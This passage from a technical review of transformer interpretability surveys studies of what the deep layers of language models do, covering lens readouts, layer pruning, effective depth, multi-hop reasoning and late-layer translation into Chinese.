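Fu and colleagues also found that entropy fell steadily with depth under both the logit lens and the tuned lens in all four models they tested, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They didn't test Pythia, in which Lad and colleagues saw entropy rise near the end. Whether the last layers sharpen or flatten predictions seems to depend on the model.

*Transformer Stages*, a teaching summary by Kowshik and Loftus (2024), describes work by Emily Cheng and colleagues on five large language models. The models' vectors had 4,096 numbers each but lay close to a curved surface with only tens of dimensions. The number of dimensions peaked in the middle layers, which seems at first to contradict the compression phase. At the peak, superficial details of the text became harder to recover, while grammar and meaning became easier. The peak was absent in untrained models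 and on random text, and it was earlier and higher in better models.

Middle layers can show both compression and a peak in dimension because Fu and colleagues measured compression in the map between layers, while dimension describes the surface the vectors lie on. The map can discard hundreds of directions and still leave the vectors on a surface of, say, 30 dimensions. Like the probes for word meaning, both results suggest that the middle layers work on something more abstract than tokens. Neither result shows which token ranks highest in those layers, so they can't show whether the layers above amplify a prediction or create one.

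A third proposal, from *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025), is that models mix, compress and refine. Early layers mix information broadly between positions. In the middle layers, the vector at the first position becomes extremely long and many heads attend to it, so little information moves between the other positions. Late layers then refine the vectors used to predict the next token. This proposal places the main boundaries where attention changes, while Lad and colleagues rely more on what the MLPs output. "Refine" is also broader than "sharpen", because it can include changing which token is ranked first.

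On some prompts, the late layers determine which of two competing answers the model gives. Kowshik and Loftus also summarise a study by Francesco Ortu and colleagues of prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. The true and false answers competed mainly in the later layers, and the model usually gave the false one from the prompt. The attention heads that helped the true answer did so mostly by suppressing the false one. When the researchers increased two attention weights in GPT-2 Small, or three in Pythia 6.9B, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%, so the true answer must have been available to the late layers.

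In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced a similar contest in Qwen3-0.6B. The model had to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it should have opened the brackets, but it wrote "First", a word from the instructions, whose logit was 5.25 higher than that of the brackets. To find out why, Tan and colleagues worked backwards from this difference and divided it among the internal states at each layer and position.

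The contributions from "First" and from the brackets in the prompt initially grew at similar rates. At layer 16, the brackets' contribution jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First". "First" then added to the stream at the final position in layers 18, 20 and 23, and the brackets did so in layers 22 and 24. "First" finished with the larger total. Both were therefore still adding large contributions late in this 28-layer model, well into the layers where the four-stage account places ensembling and what follows it.

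These numbers are shares of the final difference, not a running prediction, so the brackets' lead at layer 16 doesn't mean that a logit lens would have ranked them first there. Tan and colleagues also picked this example because its graph was informative. It still shows why a smooth average is a poor guide to a single token, which may depend on a few large contributions with opposite effects.

### Pruning the deep layers

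If deep layers mostly refine a prediction that has already formed, it should be possible to remove many of them at once. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov and colleagues, 2024) tested this on open models including Llama 2. The researchers deleted a block of consecutive layers that, taken together, barely changed the direction of the vectors passing through it, then briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. Accuracy on question-answering benchmarks hardly fell until they had removed a large fraction of the layers, up to half in some models.

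*ShortGPT* (Men and colleagues, 2024) used a similar rule for single layers. It gives each layer the score

influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output

and removes the layers with the lowest scores. Models kept most of their benchmark performance after losing about a quarter of their layers, without any retraining.

These results are consistent with Lad and colleagues' finding that the last layer is fragile. Gromov and colleagues found that the deep layers were similar to one another except for the last, and in their simplest method they deleted layers starting just below the last one and working down. The removable layers are thus mostly between the middle of the network and its end, where deleting a single layer also did little harm.

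The retraining makes the first result harder to interpret. A model that recovers after losing half its layers shows that the remaining layers can learn to work without them, but the lost layers may have mattered in the original model. ShortGPT avoids this problem, though a layer with a high cosine similarity may still re-rank tokens whose logits are close.

How much the deep layers appear to matter also depends on the benchmark. A multiple-choice question needs only one token from a short list of letters, and the correct letter may be well ahead of the others long before the last layers. Gromov and colleagues also measured how well their retrained models predicted ordinary text, and found that predictions got steadily worse as they removed more layers, even over the range where accuracy on the questions stayed nearly flat. The deep layers therefore helped with next-token prediction in ways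 the multiple-choice scores didn't measure. They may have improved calibration, or helped the model choose correctly on tokens that are harder to predict than a letter.

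## What the second half of Llama 3.1 70B does with mathematics problems

The models that Gromov and colleagues pruned kept their multiple-choice scores but got worse at predicting ordinary text, so the deleted layers had been helping with that prediction. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied the deep layers of the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families, focusing on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They make the strongest case that upper layers refine a prediction rather than build new intermediate results.

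They chose mathematics because it should require a model to build one result on another, and because earlier studies had found that models still perform well with layers skipped on most tasks, but not on mathematics. Most of their results rest on ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. These contain many tokens, but tokens from the same problem aren't independent, and all ten problems are the same kind of text.

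### The size and direction of each addition

One measurement compares the length of what a layer adds with the length of the residual stream it adds to:

relative size = ‖F(h(l))‖ / ‖h(l)‖

In the Llama models, the length of each layer's addition relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. Some decline is unavoidable because the stream gets longer. If every layer added a vector of the same length at right angles to all the others, the stream's length would grow with the square root of the number of layers. The 41st addition would then be about 16% of the stream's length and the 80th about 11%. This decline is gradual, so the stream's growth alone doesn't explain the sharp drop near the middle.

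The cosine similarity between a layer's addition and the stream shows how the layer changes the stream. A value near zero means the layer writes something new, a negative value means it erases part of what is there, and a positive value means it strengthens what is there. The values were mostly near zero or negative in the first half of the layers and mostly positive in the second half.

The part of a layer's addition that points along the residual stream has no direct effect on the logits, even though it looks like amplification, because the final normalisation cancels changes in length. It only makes other layers' additions relatively smaller. A late layer changes the prediction through the part at right angles to the stream, and the cosine doesn't show which tokens that part makes more likely.

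Qwen 3 32B was an exception. It used all its layers, and the early ones contributed less than the late ones. Its lower layers seemed to accumulate information without building on one another's outputs at earlier tokens, and the model began to combine that information from about layer 40.

### Present and future tokens

To find out what depends on a layer, Csordás and colleagues skipped it and looked at the consequences for the rest of the text:

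1. Run the model normally and record what every layer adds at every token.
2. Choose a position in the text and run the model again, skipping one layer for all tokens up to that position.
3. At the tokens after it, measure how much each later layer's addition changes relative to its normal size, and how far the output probabilities move.
4. Take the largest change over all the prompts and positions tried.

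The tokens after the chosen position still use every layer, so the skipped layer can affect them only through attention. Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the later computation a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed it little and had a minimal effect on future predictions. But when the researchers included the prediction at the current token, late layers were about as important as early ones.

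So the second half does important work, but mostly for the current token. Some of the contrast follows from the architecture, since a layer near the top has few layers above it whose attention heads could read its output. That doesn't explain a drop at the middle, where 40 layers remain. Because the scores are maximums, the finding about future tokens is more secure than the one about current tokens. None of the positions tried showed a large effect on future tokens, which is fairly convincing, but a single token can give a layer a high score on current tokens.

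Practical evidence comes from methods for speeding up language models. A model processing a prompt doesn't need to predict the prompt's own tokens, so the late layers at those positions matter only for the keys and values that later tokens will attend to. *RidgeFill* (2026) describes two methods that save work there. SwiftKV computes the late layers' keys and values from an earlier layer's output, after some retraining, and cuts the computation on the prompt by 25–50% with little loss of accuracy. POP prunes the last third of the layers while processing the prompt. Quality drops when either method skips more than half the layers, which is roughly the boundary found in the Llama experiments.

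The skipping experiment, however, holds the text fixed. When a model writes its own solution, each token it chooses becomes input for everything that follows, so a late layer can affect later tokens by changing the current one. If skipping a layer changed the chosen token at 1% of positions, the chance of at least one change in a 200-token solution would be about 87%.

This may be why the apparent importance of late layers depends so much on the test. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Only the earliest layers mattered much when they scored the models by the probability of given answers, but removing middle and deeper layers also did substantial damage when the models had to write out their answers. On GSM8K, removing single attention heads from the last layer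 of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by about 0.6 in the worst cases. No attention head comes after that layer, so its heads can affect the rest of the solution only through the tokens the model writes.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing layers near the middle damaged elementary arithmetic even in a test that didn't require the model to write anything, so accumulated slips don't fully explain the damage. In the written tests, removing middle layers caused the arithmetic failures in Llama, while removing deeper layers caused them in Qwen.

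### Refining without settling the order

Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens to compare each layer's prediction with the final output. They measured the KL divergence between the two and the share of the final top five tokens that were already in the layer's top five. By both measures, the predictions approached the final output mainly in the second half of the layers. They concluded that the second half only refines the output distribution, and called it surprising that models use so much of their capacity for this when most uses depend only on the few most probable tokens.

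But "refining" here includes re-ranking. The skipping experiment measured the straight-line distance between two sets of output probabilities, which can't distinguish sharpening from re-ranking. If tokens A and B have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a change to 0.65 and 0.35 sharpens the prediction and a change to 0.45 and 0.55 reverses the ranking, but the distance is 0.14 in both cases. A rising overlap in the top five also means the lens's candidates are still changing.

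*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) shows the size of this problem by applying the same methods to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It defines *effective depth* as the layer at which a model switches from building features to refining them, and locates that layer in three ways: where the average cosine similarity turns from negative to positive, where the lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and where the top-five overlap first exceeds 0.3. The table gives each of these layers as a share of total depth, measured on GSM8K. The "R1" versions are the same models after training on long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

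| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| R1 version | 28 | 61% | 7% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| R1 version | 28 | 61% | 89% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| R1 version | 48 | 65% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |
| R1 version | 64 | 67% | 88% | 92% |

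Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models use a similar share of their layers as smaller models do, and that reasoning training doesn't make a model compute more deeply at each token. If so, models trained this way would reason better because they write more steps. Consistent with this, *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) found that the layers most critical for mathematics were the same before and after post-training.

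The measures give different starting points for refinement, though. In the 14-billion-parameter model, layers begin to strengthen the stream at 65% of the depth, but the lens's top five overlaps the final top five by less than a third until 96%. Either the late layers are still bringing in new candidates, or the lens fails to detect candidates that are already there. Either way, the point where the cosine turns positive is a poor guide to when the model's choice of token is settled. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, and the 7% in the table is an obvious example.

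A low effective depth can also mean less than it seems to. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use a different definition, based on how similar the streams at different layers are. With L layers and ρ(k) as the average similarity between layers k apart, it is

effective depth = L / ( 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k) )

This equals L if the layers' states are completely unrelated and 1 if they are identical. But each state contains everything earlier layers added, so the states are bound to be similar. Gahtan and colleagues prove that if every layer's addition is unrelated to all the others, the result is 2L/(L + 1). An 80-layer model whose layers all did something different would therefore score just under 2. Fifteen of the sixteen models they measured scored below this reference value, including Llama 3.1 8B, which was 24% lower. Correlations between the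 layers' additions explain most of the gap. Gahtan and colleagues caution against taking a low score as evidence that a model leaves its layers unused.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model builds one result on another, a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels, and MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain a known number of facts. They took 20 random examples at each level. With e(l) as the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens, they calculated

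depth score = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

This is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance, so it rises if the later layers matter more. It didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

They also replaced the residual stream at a single token with an uninformative average, starting at different layers, to find how deep in the network the model still used that token. If the model worked out a sum step by step, it should use the last number until a later layer than the first. In the arithmetic examples tested, Llama 3.1 70B stopped using each number at about the same depth. The researchers infer that the model handles the whole expression in parallel.

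The depth score measures effects on future tokens, so it would barely register a late layer that combined two facts to produce the current token. It could easily miss a step like the one in GPT-2 Medium, which turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" at the position where it was about to write the answer. The result therefore supports the claim that late layers don't prepare intermediate results for future tokens more strongly than the claim that they don't combine results at all.

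Other evidence shows that models combine facts, at least over two steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of whichever state researchers inserted into its activations. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes studies in which early layers identify the intermediate entity and later layers use it to complete the answer. Both steps could still take place in the first half of a deep model. For longer chains, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found in GPT-J and a Llama 3 model that the layers at which the entities become decodable don't follow the order of the steps.

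Hu and colleagues report no consistent change in effective depth between HellaSwag, a test of everyday plausibility, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the high-school contest AIME. There is slight evidence of a change in their cosine measure. Its turning point was one to four layers higher for AIME than for HellaSwag in seven of the twelve models, and lower in none. But the pattern did not appear between the two mathematics tests, which differ greatly in difficulty, so the shift may have more to do with the kind of text than with difficulty.

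### Family relations with two to ten steps

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, designed a test in which only the number of steps, or hops, changes. Each prompt is a short story about a family that stops just before a word for how two members are related, which the model must supply. In one two-hop story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, so Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". The longest stories have ten hops. Every answer is one of 14 single-token words, so the model has to produce it in one pass through the layers. The researchers generated 100 stories for each number of hops and tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families with up to 14 billion parameters.

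They used the logit lens to find the layer at which the right word appeared. Family words became decodable about two thirds of the way up, and then the last layers of almost all the models spread the probability out again. In most smaller models, accuracy was poor throughout and started to rise at the same layer for every number of hops. In several of the largest, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy started to rise several layers earlier on easier stories than on harder ones.

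The researchers used activation patching to track how information moves between tokens. For example, they changed "brother" to "father" in a story, then restored the original internal state at one token and one layer. If restoring the state at the changed word brings back the original answer, the model still depends on information at that position. If restoring it at the final token brings back the answer, the information has already arrived there. In longer stories, information generally began to leave the changed word at an earlier layer. It also reached the final token earlier on average, except in a set of stories with more varied relations.

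Curth and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for pretrained models is limited. They found clearer evidence when they trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. They compared full finetuning, which changes every weight, with LoRA, which here trained only small additions to the attention weights. Both kinds of model learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on, and both used more layers to move information between tokens when the chain was longer. Only the fully finetuned models also took longer to reach the right answer on harder stories.

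In using depth this way, the fully finetuned models lost their general language ability. For GPT-2 Large, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 16 to above 1,000. The fully finetuned models also did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, while the LoRA models still did well. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that uses all its layers on the training stories has none left for longer ones. They also think that having to predict all kinds of text limits how many layers a general model can devote to a chain of reasoning.

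Csordás and colleagues had also found some signs of this. Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, particularly if they weren't also trained to predict the questions. Finetuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic made only a marginal difference. So the transformer architecture doesn't require a fixed depth of computation, but that depth may be hard to change after general pretraining.

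### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from averaging. Most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict, such as the second half of a word or a number copied from the line above. If one token in 50 needed ten more layers on a harder problem, the average would rise by only 0.2 layers. Curth and colleagues avoid this by looking at one token that contains all the difficulty, and they cite averaging as a reason Hu and colleagues might have missed the effect.

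Difficulty also means different things in the two designs. A contest problem may be hard because it needs an unusual idea or a long solution, and a model that writes out its steps can spread the work over more tokens without doing more work on each one. With a ten-hop story, the model has to answer without writing out steps. When Curth and colleagues applied the size and cosine measures to their own stories, they found the same broad trends with depth as the earlier studies, and only mixed differences between easy and hard stories in pretrained models. The lens and patching were more sensitive to the number of hops.

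The family-relation study also used different models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, so it doesn't directly contradict the result for Llama 3.1 70B. The largest models' success at earlier layers on easy stories isn't quite the same as stopping early, since a model may have computed an answer before the lens could read it.

### The same computation in smaller steps

Csordás and colleagues found that depth was a highly significant predictor of benchmark scores among 132 base models, even after accounting for width. It isn't obvious why deeper models do better if the extra layers don't let them take more steps. To see what those layers add, the researchers compared the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the 48-layer 14B version. For every pairing of a layer in the smaller model with a layer in the larger one, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the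 smaller model's. This took more than 1,300 maps and 80 GPU-days of training.

Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread the same kind of computation over more layers. If it had repeated the smaller model's computation and then gone further, its middle layers should have matched the smaller model's last layers. The match between middle layers is the informative part, because the first and last layers would match in almost any pair of models, since both models start from token embeddings and end with a next-token prediction. However, the result comes from a single pair of models, and a linear map can leave out anything that only the larger model does.

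*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) found similar stretching in transformers of different depths trained on the same artificial data. Under the theory, predictions should get worse when a model has fewer than a minimum number of layers. Stretching would be expected once the model has enough layers for the task.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tried to work out how much the extra layers help. They modelled a language model's loss as a sum of separate terms for its width m, its depth ℓ and the amount of training data D:

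loss = a / m^α + b / ℓ^β + c / D^γ + constant

Fitting this to about 200 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave β = 1.2 ± 0.3. The part of the loss that depends on depth is therefore roughly proportional to 1/ℓ, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves it.

Their explanation is that many layers make noisy estimates of the same thing and the errors partly cancel. If each of ℓ layers contributes an independent error of size 1/ℓ, the errors add up like a random walk, for a total of √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, which makes it proportional to 1/ℓ. For layers that instead take small steps along a smooth path, theory and a fully trained toy model both gave a loss proportional to 1/ℓ³. But the toy model also gave about 1/ℓ for a smooth path when training was incomplete, so the exponent alone can't distinguish the two explanations.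 In real models, however, the additions of neighbouring layers pointed in largely unrelated directions, which doesn't fit a smooth path.

Averaging, like other refinement, can change which of two closely ranked tokens comes first. It isn't specific to the upper half of the model. In Pythia 410M, the vectors for nearly all tokens turned by similar small angles throughout the middle layers, and by almost a right angle in the first and last layers. This differs from the sharp boundary that Csordás and colleagues found halfway up Llama 3.1 70B.

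Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker form of step-by-step computation, in which groups of layers have different functions and averaging happens within each group. They corrupted the landmark's name in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored single internal states of Pythia 12B. An earlier group of layers seemed to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and a later group seemed to extract "Seattle" from it. Circuits and refinement could coexist this way, with extra depth adding layers to each group.

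### Protein models

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a transformer can learn to predict missing or following amino acids much as it predicts words. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the depth experiments on 26 variants from seven families of protein models. Many of these models use the context on both sides to predict masked positions, so they have no future tokens. For these models, the paper measured how skipping a layer at some positions affected other masked positions.

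In most models, late layers again had little effect on computation in other layers, and in several families the pattern was stronger in larger models. Skipping much of the second half of the 15-billion-parameter ESM2, from a widely used family of protein models, had little effect on later layers. So the pattern doesn't depend on human language or on predicting the next token.

The lens results look more like sharpening than the Qwen results do. In many of the protein models, the top amino acid in early layers already matched the final one fairly often, while the KL divergence fell mostly in later layers. But with only about 20 amino acids to choose from, the top choice will match by chance far more often than among tens of thousands of tokens, which weakens the comparison. So does the tuned lens, which Siji and colleagues also used, because it can make a prediction look settled too early.

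In contrast, ESM3, which processes both a protein's sequence and its structure, hardly improved at predicting the effects of mutations until after the first 60% of its layers. Its early layers represented the same protein's sequence and structure very similarly, so the researchers suggest that those layers mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form.

ProGen3 was another partial exception, as the weakness of its late layers didn't increase with size. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) investigates whether such sparsity counteracts the growth in the stream's variance that pushes deep layers towards passing their input through unchanged. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that language models use their depth more effectively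 if they start with few layers and more are added in the middle of the network during training.

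## Late layers that change the answer: multiple choice and translation

Most of the depth measurements on Llama and Qwen can't separate sharpening from re-ranking. Recording which token ranks first at each layer, and how often it later loses that place, is more direct. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B using the tuned lens, and calls the resulting pattern "guess-then-refine".

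### Guesses based on word frequency

Gupta and colleagues gave the models Wikipedia passages that broke off at random points and grouped tokens by how common they are. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia 6.9B, they made up more than 75% of the first layer's top guesses but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of those common-token guesses. When the first layer's top guess was outside the thousand most common tokens, later layers replaced it almost every time.

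These figures describe the first layer. Even with an overturn rate of 80% there, all the changes could happen in the lower half of the model, and the upper layers might never change an answer. The rate falls with depth and reaches zero at the last layer, whose top token is by definition the final prediction. Whether the sharpening view holds depends on how much of the fall comes late, and this varies with the kind of token.

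It is also unclear whether the early guesses come from the model or the lens. A translator with no information about the prompt can do no better than output the model's average distribution, in which the same common token always ranks first. The tuned lens worked much like this in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gupta and colleagues checked that the lens gave each token about the same average probability as the model's final output did, but a lens that always output the average distribution would pass that test perfectly. In a stronger check, they retrained the lens for Pythia with the influence of "the" on training cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers. The logit lens mostly showed rare tokens there, probably because it can't decode those layers and nearly all tokens in the vocabulary are rare.

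### Collecting the options, then choosing

The same researchers followed four tasks with a fixed set of answers. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, and another was SST, in which the model labels a sentence as positive or negative. Each prompt began with four worked examples. Within about the first half of the layers, the valid options rose to the top few places in the tuned lens's ranking, but their order kept changing after that. On MMLU, Pythia's top-ranked letter switched repeatedly, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On SST, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

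Average ranks don't show how many individual answers changed. But if the lens ranks "positive" first for nearly every sentence at some layer, the layers above it must change the top-ranked label for the sentences that the model finally labels negative. At face value, then, the second half of the network determines the answer.

Gupta and colleagues tested their account with activation patching, which doesn't require a lens. They copied the residual stream from the position where the model was about to answer an SST prompt into the same layer and corresponding position of an MMLU prompt. When they patched early layers, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. When they patched layers from around the middle onwards, it answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative".

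They compared the depth of this switch with the first layer at which the tuned lens's top predictions were all valid options (the top four for MMLU and the top two for SST). The two depths matched in three of the models. In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed the switch too late, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an option, stayed near the top for SST.

This is good evidence that the set of possible answers is in place by about mid-depth. It doesn't show when the model chooses among them, because the test counted "positive" and "negative" as the same outcome. To find the layer where the model chooses, an experimenter would have to copy states between two prompts with the same options but different answers.

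In *Language Defaults Before Content*, a study of translation, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took four-option reading-comprehension questions that a model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They copied the state at the last token from the successful run into the failing one. In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, copying at layer 16 gave an accuracy of 22%, about what guessing would give. Copying at layer 17 gave 71%, and in 80% of cases the model gave the same letter as in the successful run. A state copied from a different question never raised accuracy much above 25%. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same jump, at 59% and 44% of their depth.

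So halfway through the layers, the last position already contained enough information to determine the letter in most cases. These models were different from those Gupta and colleagues studied, although Llama 3.1 8B is closely related to Llama 3 8B. Still, the result suggests that much of the late switching between letters comes from converting an existing choice into logits. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, too, the choice between the names came before the logits reflected it. An earlier choice would also help explain why pruned models can keep their multiple-choice scores, since brief retraining could teach the remaining layers to do the conversion.

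### Which tokens settle late

For ordinary text, Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked the model's final prediction first, using 100,000 passages for each part of speech. In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first ranked top at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives didn't rank top until nearly layer 20. The researchers conclude that models use fewer layers for easier tokens.

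This conclusion is shaky for determiners, because a lens that predicts "the" by default will be right early whenever the final prediction is "the". Suppose that in 1,000 passages an early layer predicts "the" 400 times, the final prediction is "the" 80 times, and the layer is right about 72 of those 80. That 90% match makes "the" look settled early, but the final prediction differs in 82% of the passages where the layer predicts "the", which makes the early prediction look like a placeholder.

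Their early-exit check has the same weakness. It measured how often the lens's top token at a middle layer matched the final one. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for content words. But the check sorted passages by the final token, which isn't available to a system that stops at layer 10. Counting from the last time a token took first place, rather than the first time, gave similar results, so brief lucky guesses can't explain the pattern, though a lasting default to function words and punctuation still could.

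The result for content words is more informative because they are rarely default guesses. On average, they don't become the top prediction until more than halfway up the model, so the upper layers must do some re-ranking for many of them. The tuned lens may place this change too early, since it can predict the results of later computation, or too late, if its linear map can't decode the form in which an answer is stored.

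Factual answers showed a similar spread across layers. Gupta and colleagues compared one-, two- and three-token answers to MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly. Single-token answers first became the top prediction at around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. The first token of a longer answer did so at about layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first, second and third tokens became the top prediction at average layers of about 27, 20 and 12, respectively.

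The later tokens are easier because the earlier ones are already in the text. Once a model has written "New York", it can add "City" with little information about where the Statue of Liberty is. It is less clear why the first token of a long answer takes so many layers. The researchers suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. But when the models recalled a wrong fact, the first token of a long answer took no more layers than a single-token answer. Facts with long answers may also just be more obscure, which could explain the extra layers. Whatever the reason, an average of 27 out of 32 layers means that the answer often becomes the top prediction very near the end.

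### English words on the way to Chinese

Translation gives the clearest example of a prediction that looks settled and then changes. Wendler and colleagues studied the three sizes of Llama 2, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. Their training text is 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt contained no English. It listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" for the model to translate as "花" (flower).

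The researchers used Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so the logit lens gives one probability for "花" and one for "flower" at each layer. They also had the models repeat a word or fill in a missing one, and ran the tests in German, French and Russian.

In translation to Chinese, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle. The Chinese word then overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers. The table shows these three phases in the 80-layer model, with entropy in bits (the maximum is about 15).

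| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

*Token energy* measures how much of the residual stream the unembedding responds to:

energy² = (average squared cosine between h and each token's column) / (average squared cosine between pairs of columns)

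A value of 100% would mean that the stream is as close to the vocabulary as a typical token's own column. At 20%, most of the stream is in directions that have little effect on the logits, even while the lens gives "flower" a high probability.

The last ten layers replace an intermediate prediction that has had low entropy and a stable leading language for thirty layers, which are normally signs that the answer has been found. This is re-ranking by the definitions used for the other cases, although only the word changes and the concept stays the same. An answer taken from layer 60 would therefore have the right meaning but be in the wrong language.

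Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, and so did Llama 2 7B when translating into Estonian. The main exception was repeating a Chinese word, where Chinese rose at least as early as English. Wendler and colleagues suspect tokenization is the reason. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian, and the detour through English seems shorter when the vocabulary contains whole words from the target language. Late layers can also change the script. In examples from *The Latin Substrate*, the logit lens shows pieces of words in Latin letters within the last ten layers.

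### Whether the middle layers work in English

Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English tokens than to others because the training text was mostly English. On this account, the last layers express the concept as a word in the required language and discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token, which would explain the late rise in token energy. Wendler and colleagues don't conclude that the model translates "fleur" into English and then into Chinese.

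Another possibility is that the English comes from the unembedding. Suppose a middle-layer vector contains 10 units of the concept "flower" and nothing about language. If the column for "flower" has a weight of 0.9 on that concept and the column for "花" has 0.5, their logits are 9 and 5, and the lens makes the English word about 55 times as probable. Now suppose a late layer adds 10 units in a direction that stands for Chinese, on which the two columns have weights of −0.4 and 0.85. The logits become 5 and 13.5, so the top token changes from "flower" to "花" even though the model never had an English answer.

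He, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparse Readout Prism* that the readout can change which language a layer appears to use. They used the Jacobian lens, which decodes a middle layer through its average effect on later outputs, estimated from a sample of text. They fitted one version on English text and another on Chinese, then applied both to the same internal states. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English version decoded layer 26 of Qwen3.5 9B as "London" and the Chinese version as "伦敦", the Chinese name for the city.

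Across the layers He and colleagues tested, the two versions of the lens gave different top tokens on 51–80% of prompts in Qwen3.5 9B and 64–100% in Ministral 3 8B. In Ministral, they also compared two versions fitted on different texts in the same language, and these differed on only 1–10% of prompts. At layer 26 of Qwen, the same component of the unembedding contributed most to both versions' top tokens on 75% of prompts. The two versions therefore often detected the same content but assigned it different words.

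The logit lens isn't fitted to any text, so this result doesn't directly undermine the Llama 2 experiment. But the unembedding was also trained on mostly English text and could introduce a similar bias, so an English word in the readout is weak evidence that the model is working in English.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for the stronger claim that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They had four models write whole sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens readouts. For Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the model trained on the most languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, function words such as prepositions and determiners rarely did.

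These figures depend on the unembedding too, but Schut and colleagues also intervened on the models. They added a vector for a topic, such as animals, to the residual stream and counted how often the intended word appeared in the output. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. This supports the idea that the model itself tilts towards English. Alternatively, a model trained mostly on English may represent English sentences with less noise, which would give a cleaner vector for a concept that all its languages share.

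### Separating the language from the concept

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to find out at which layers Llama 2 7B determines the output language and the concept. For example, they paired a prompt for the Italian word for "book" with a prompt for the Chinese word for "lemon". They copied the state at the last token from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and repeated this across 200 such pairs. The layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

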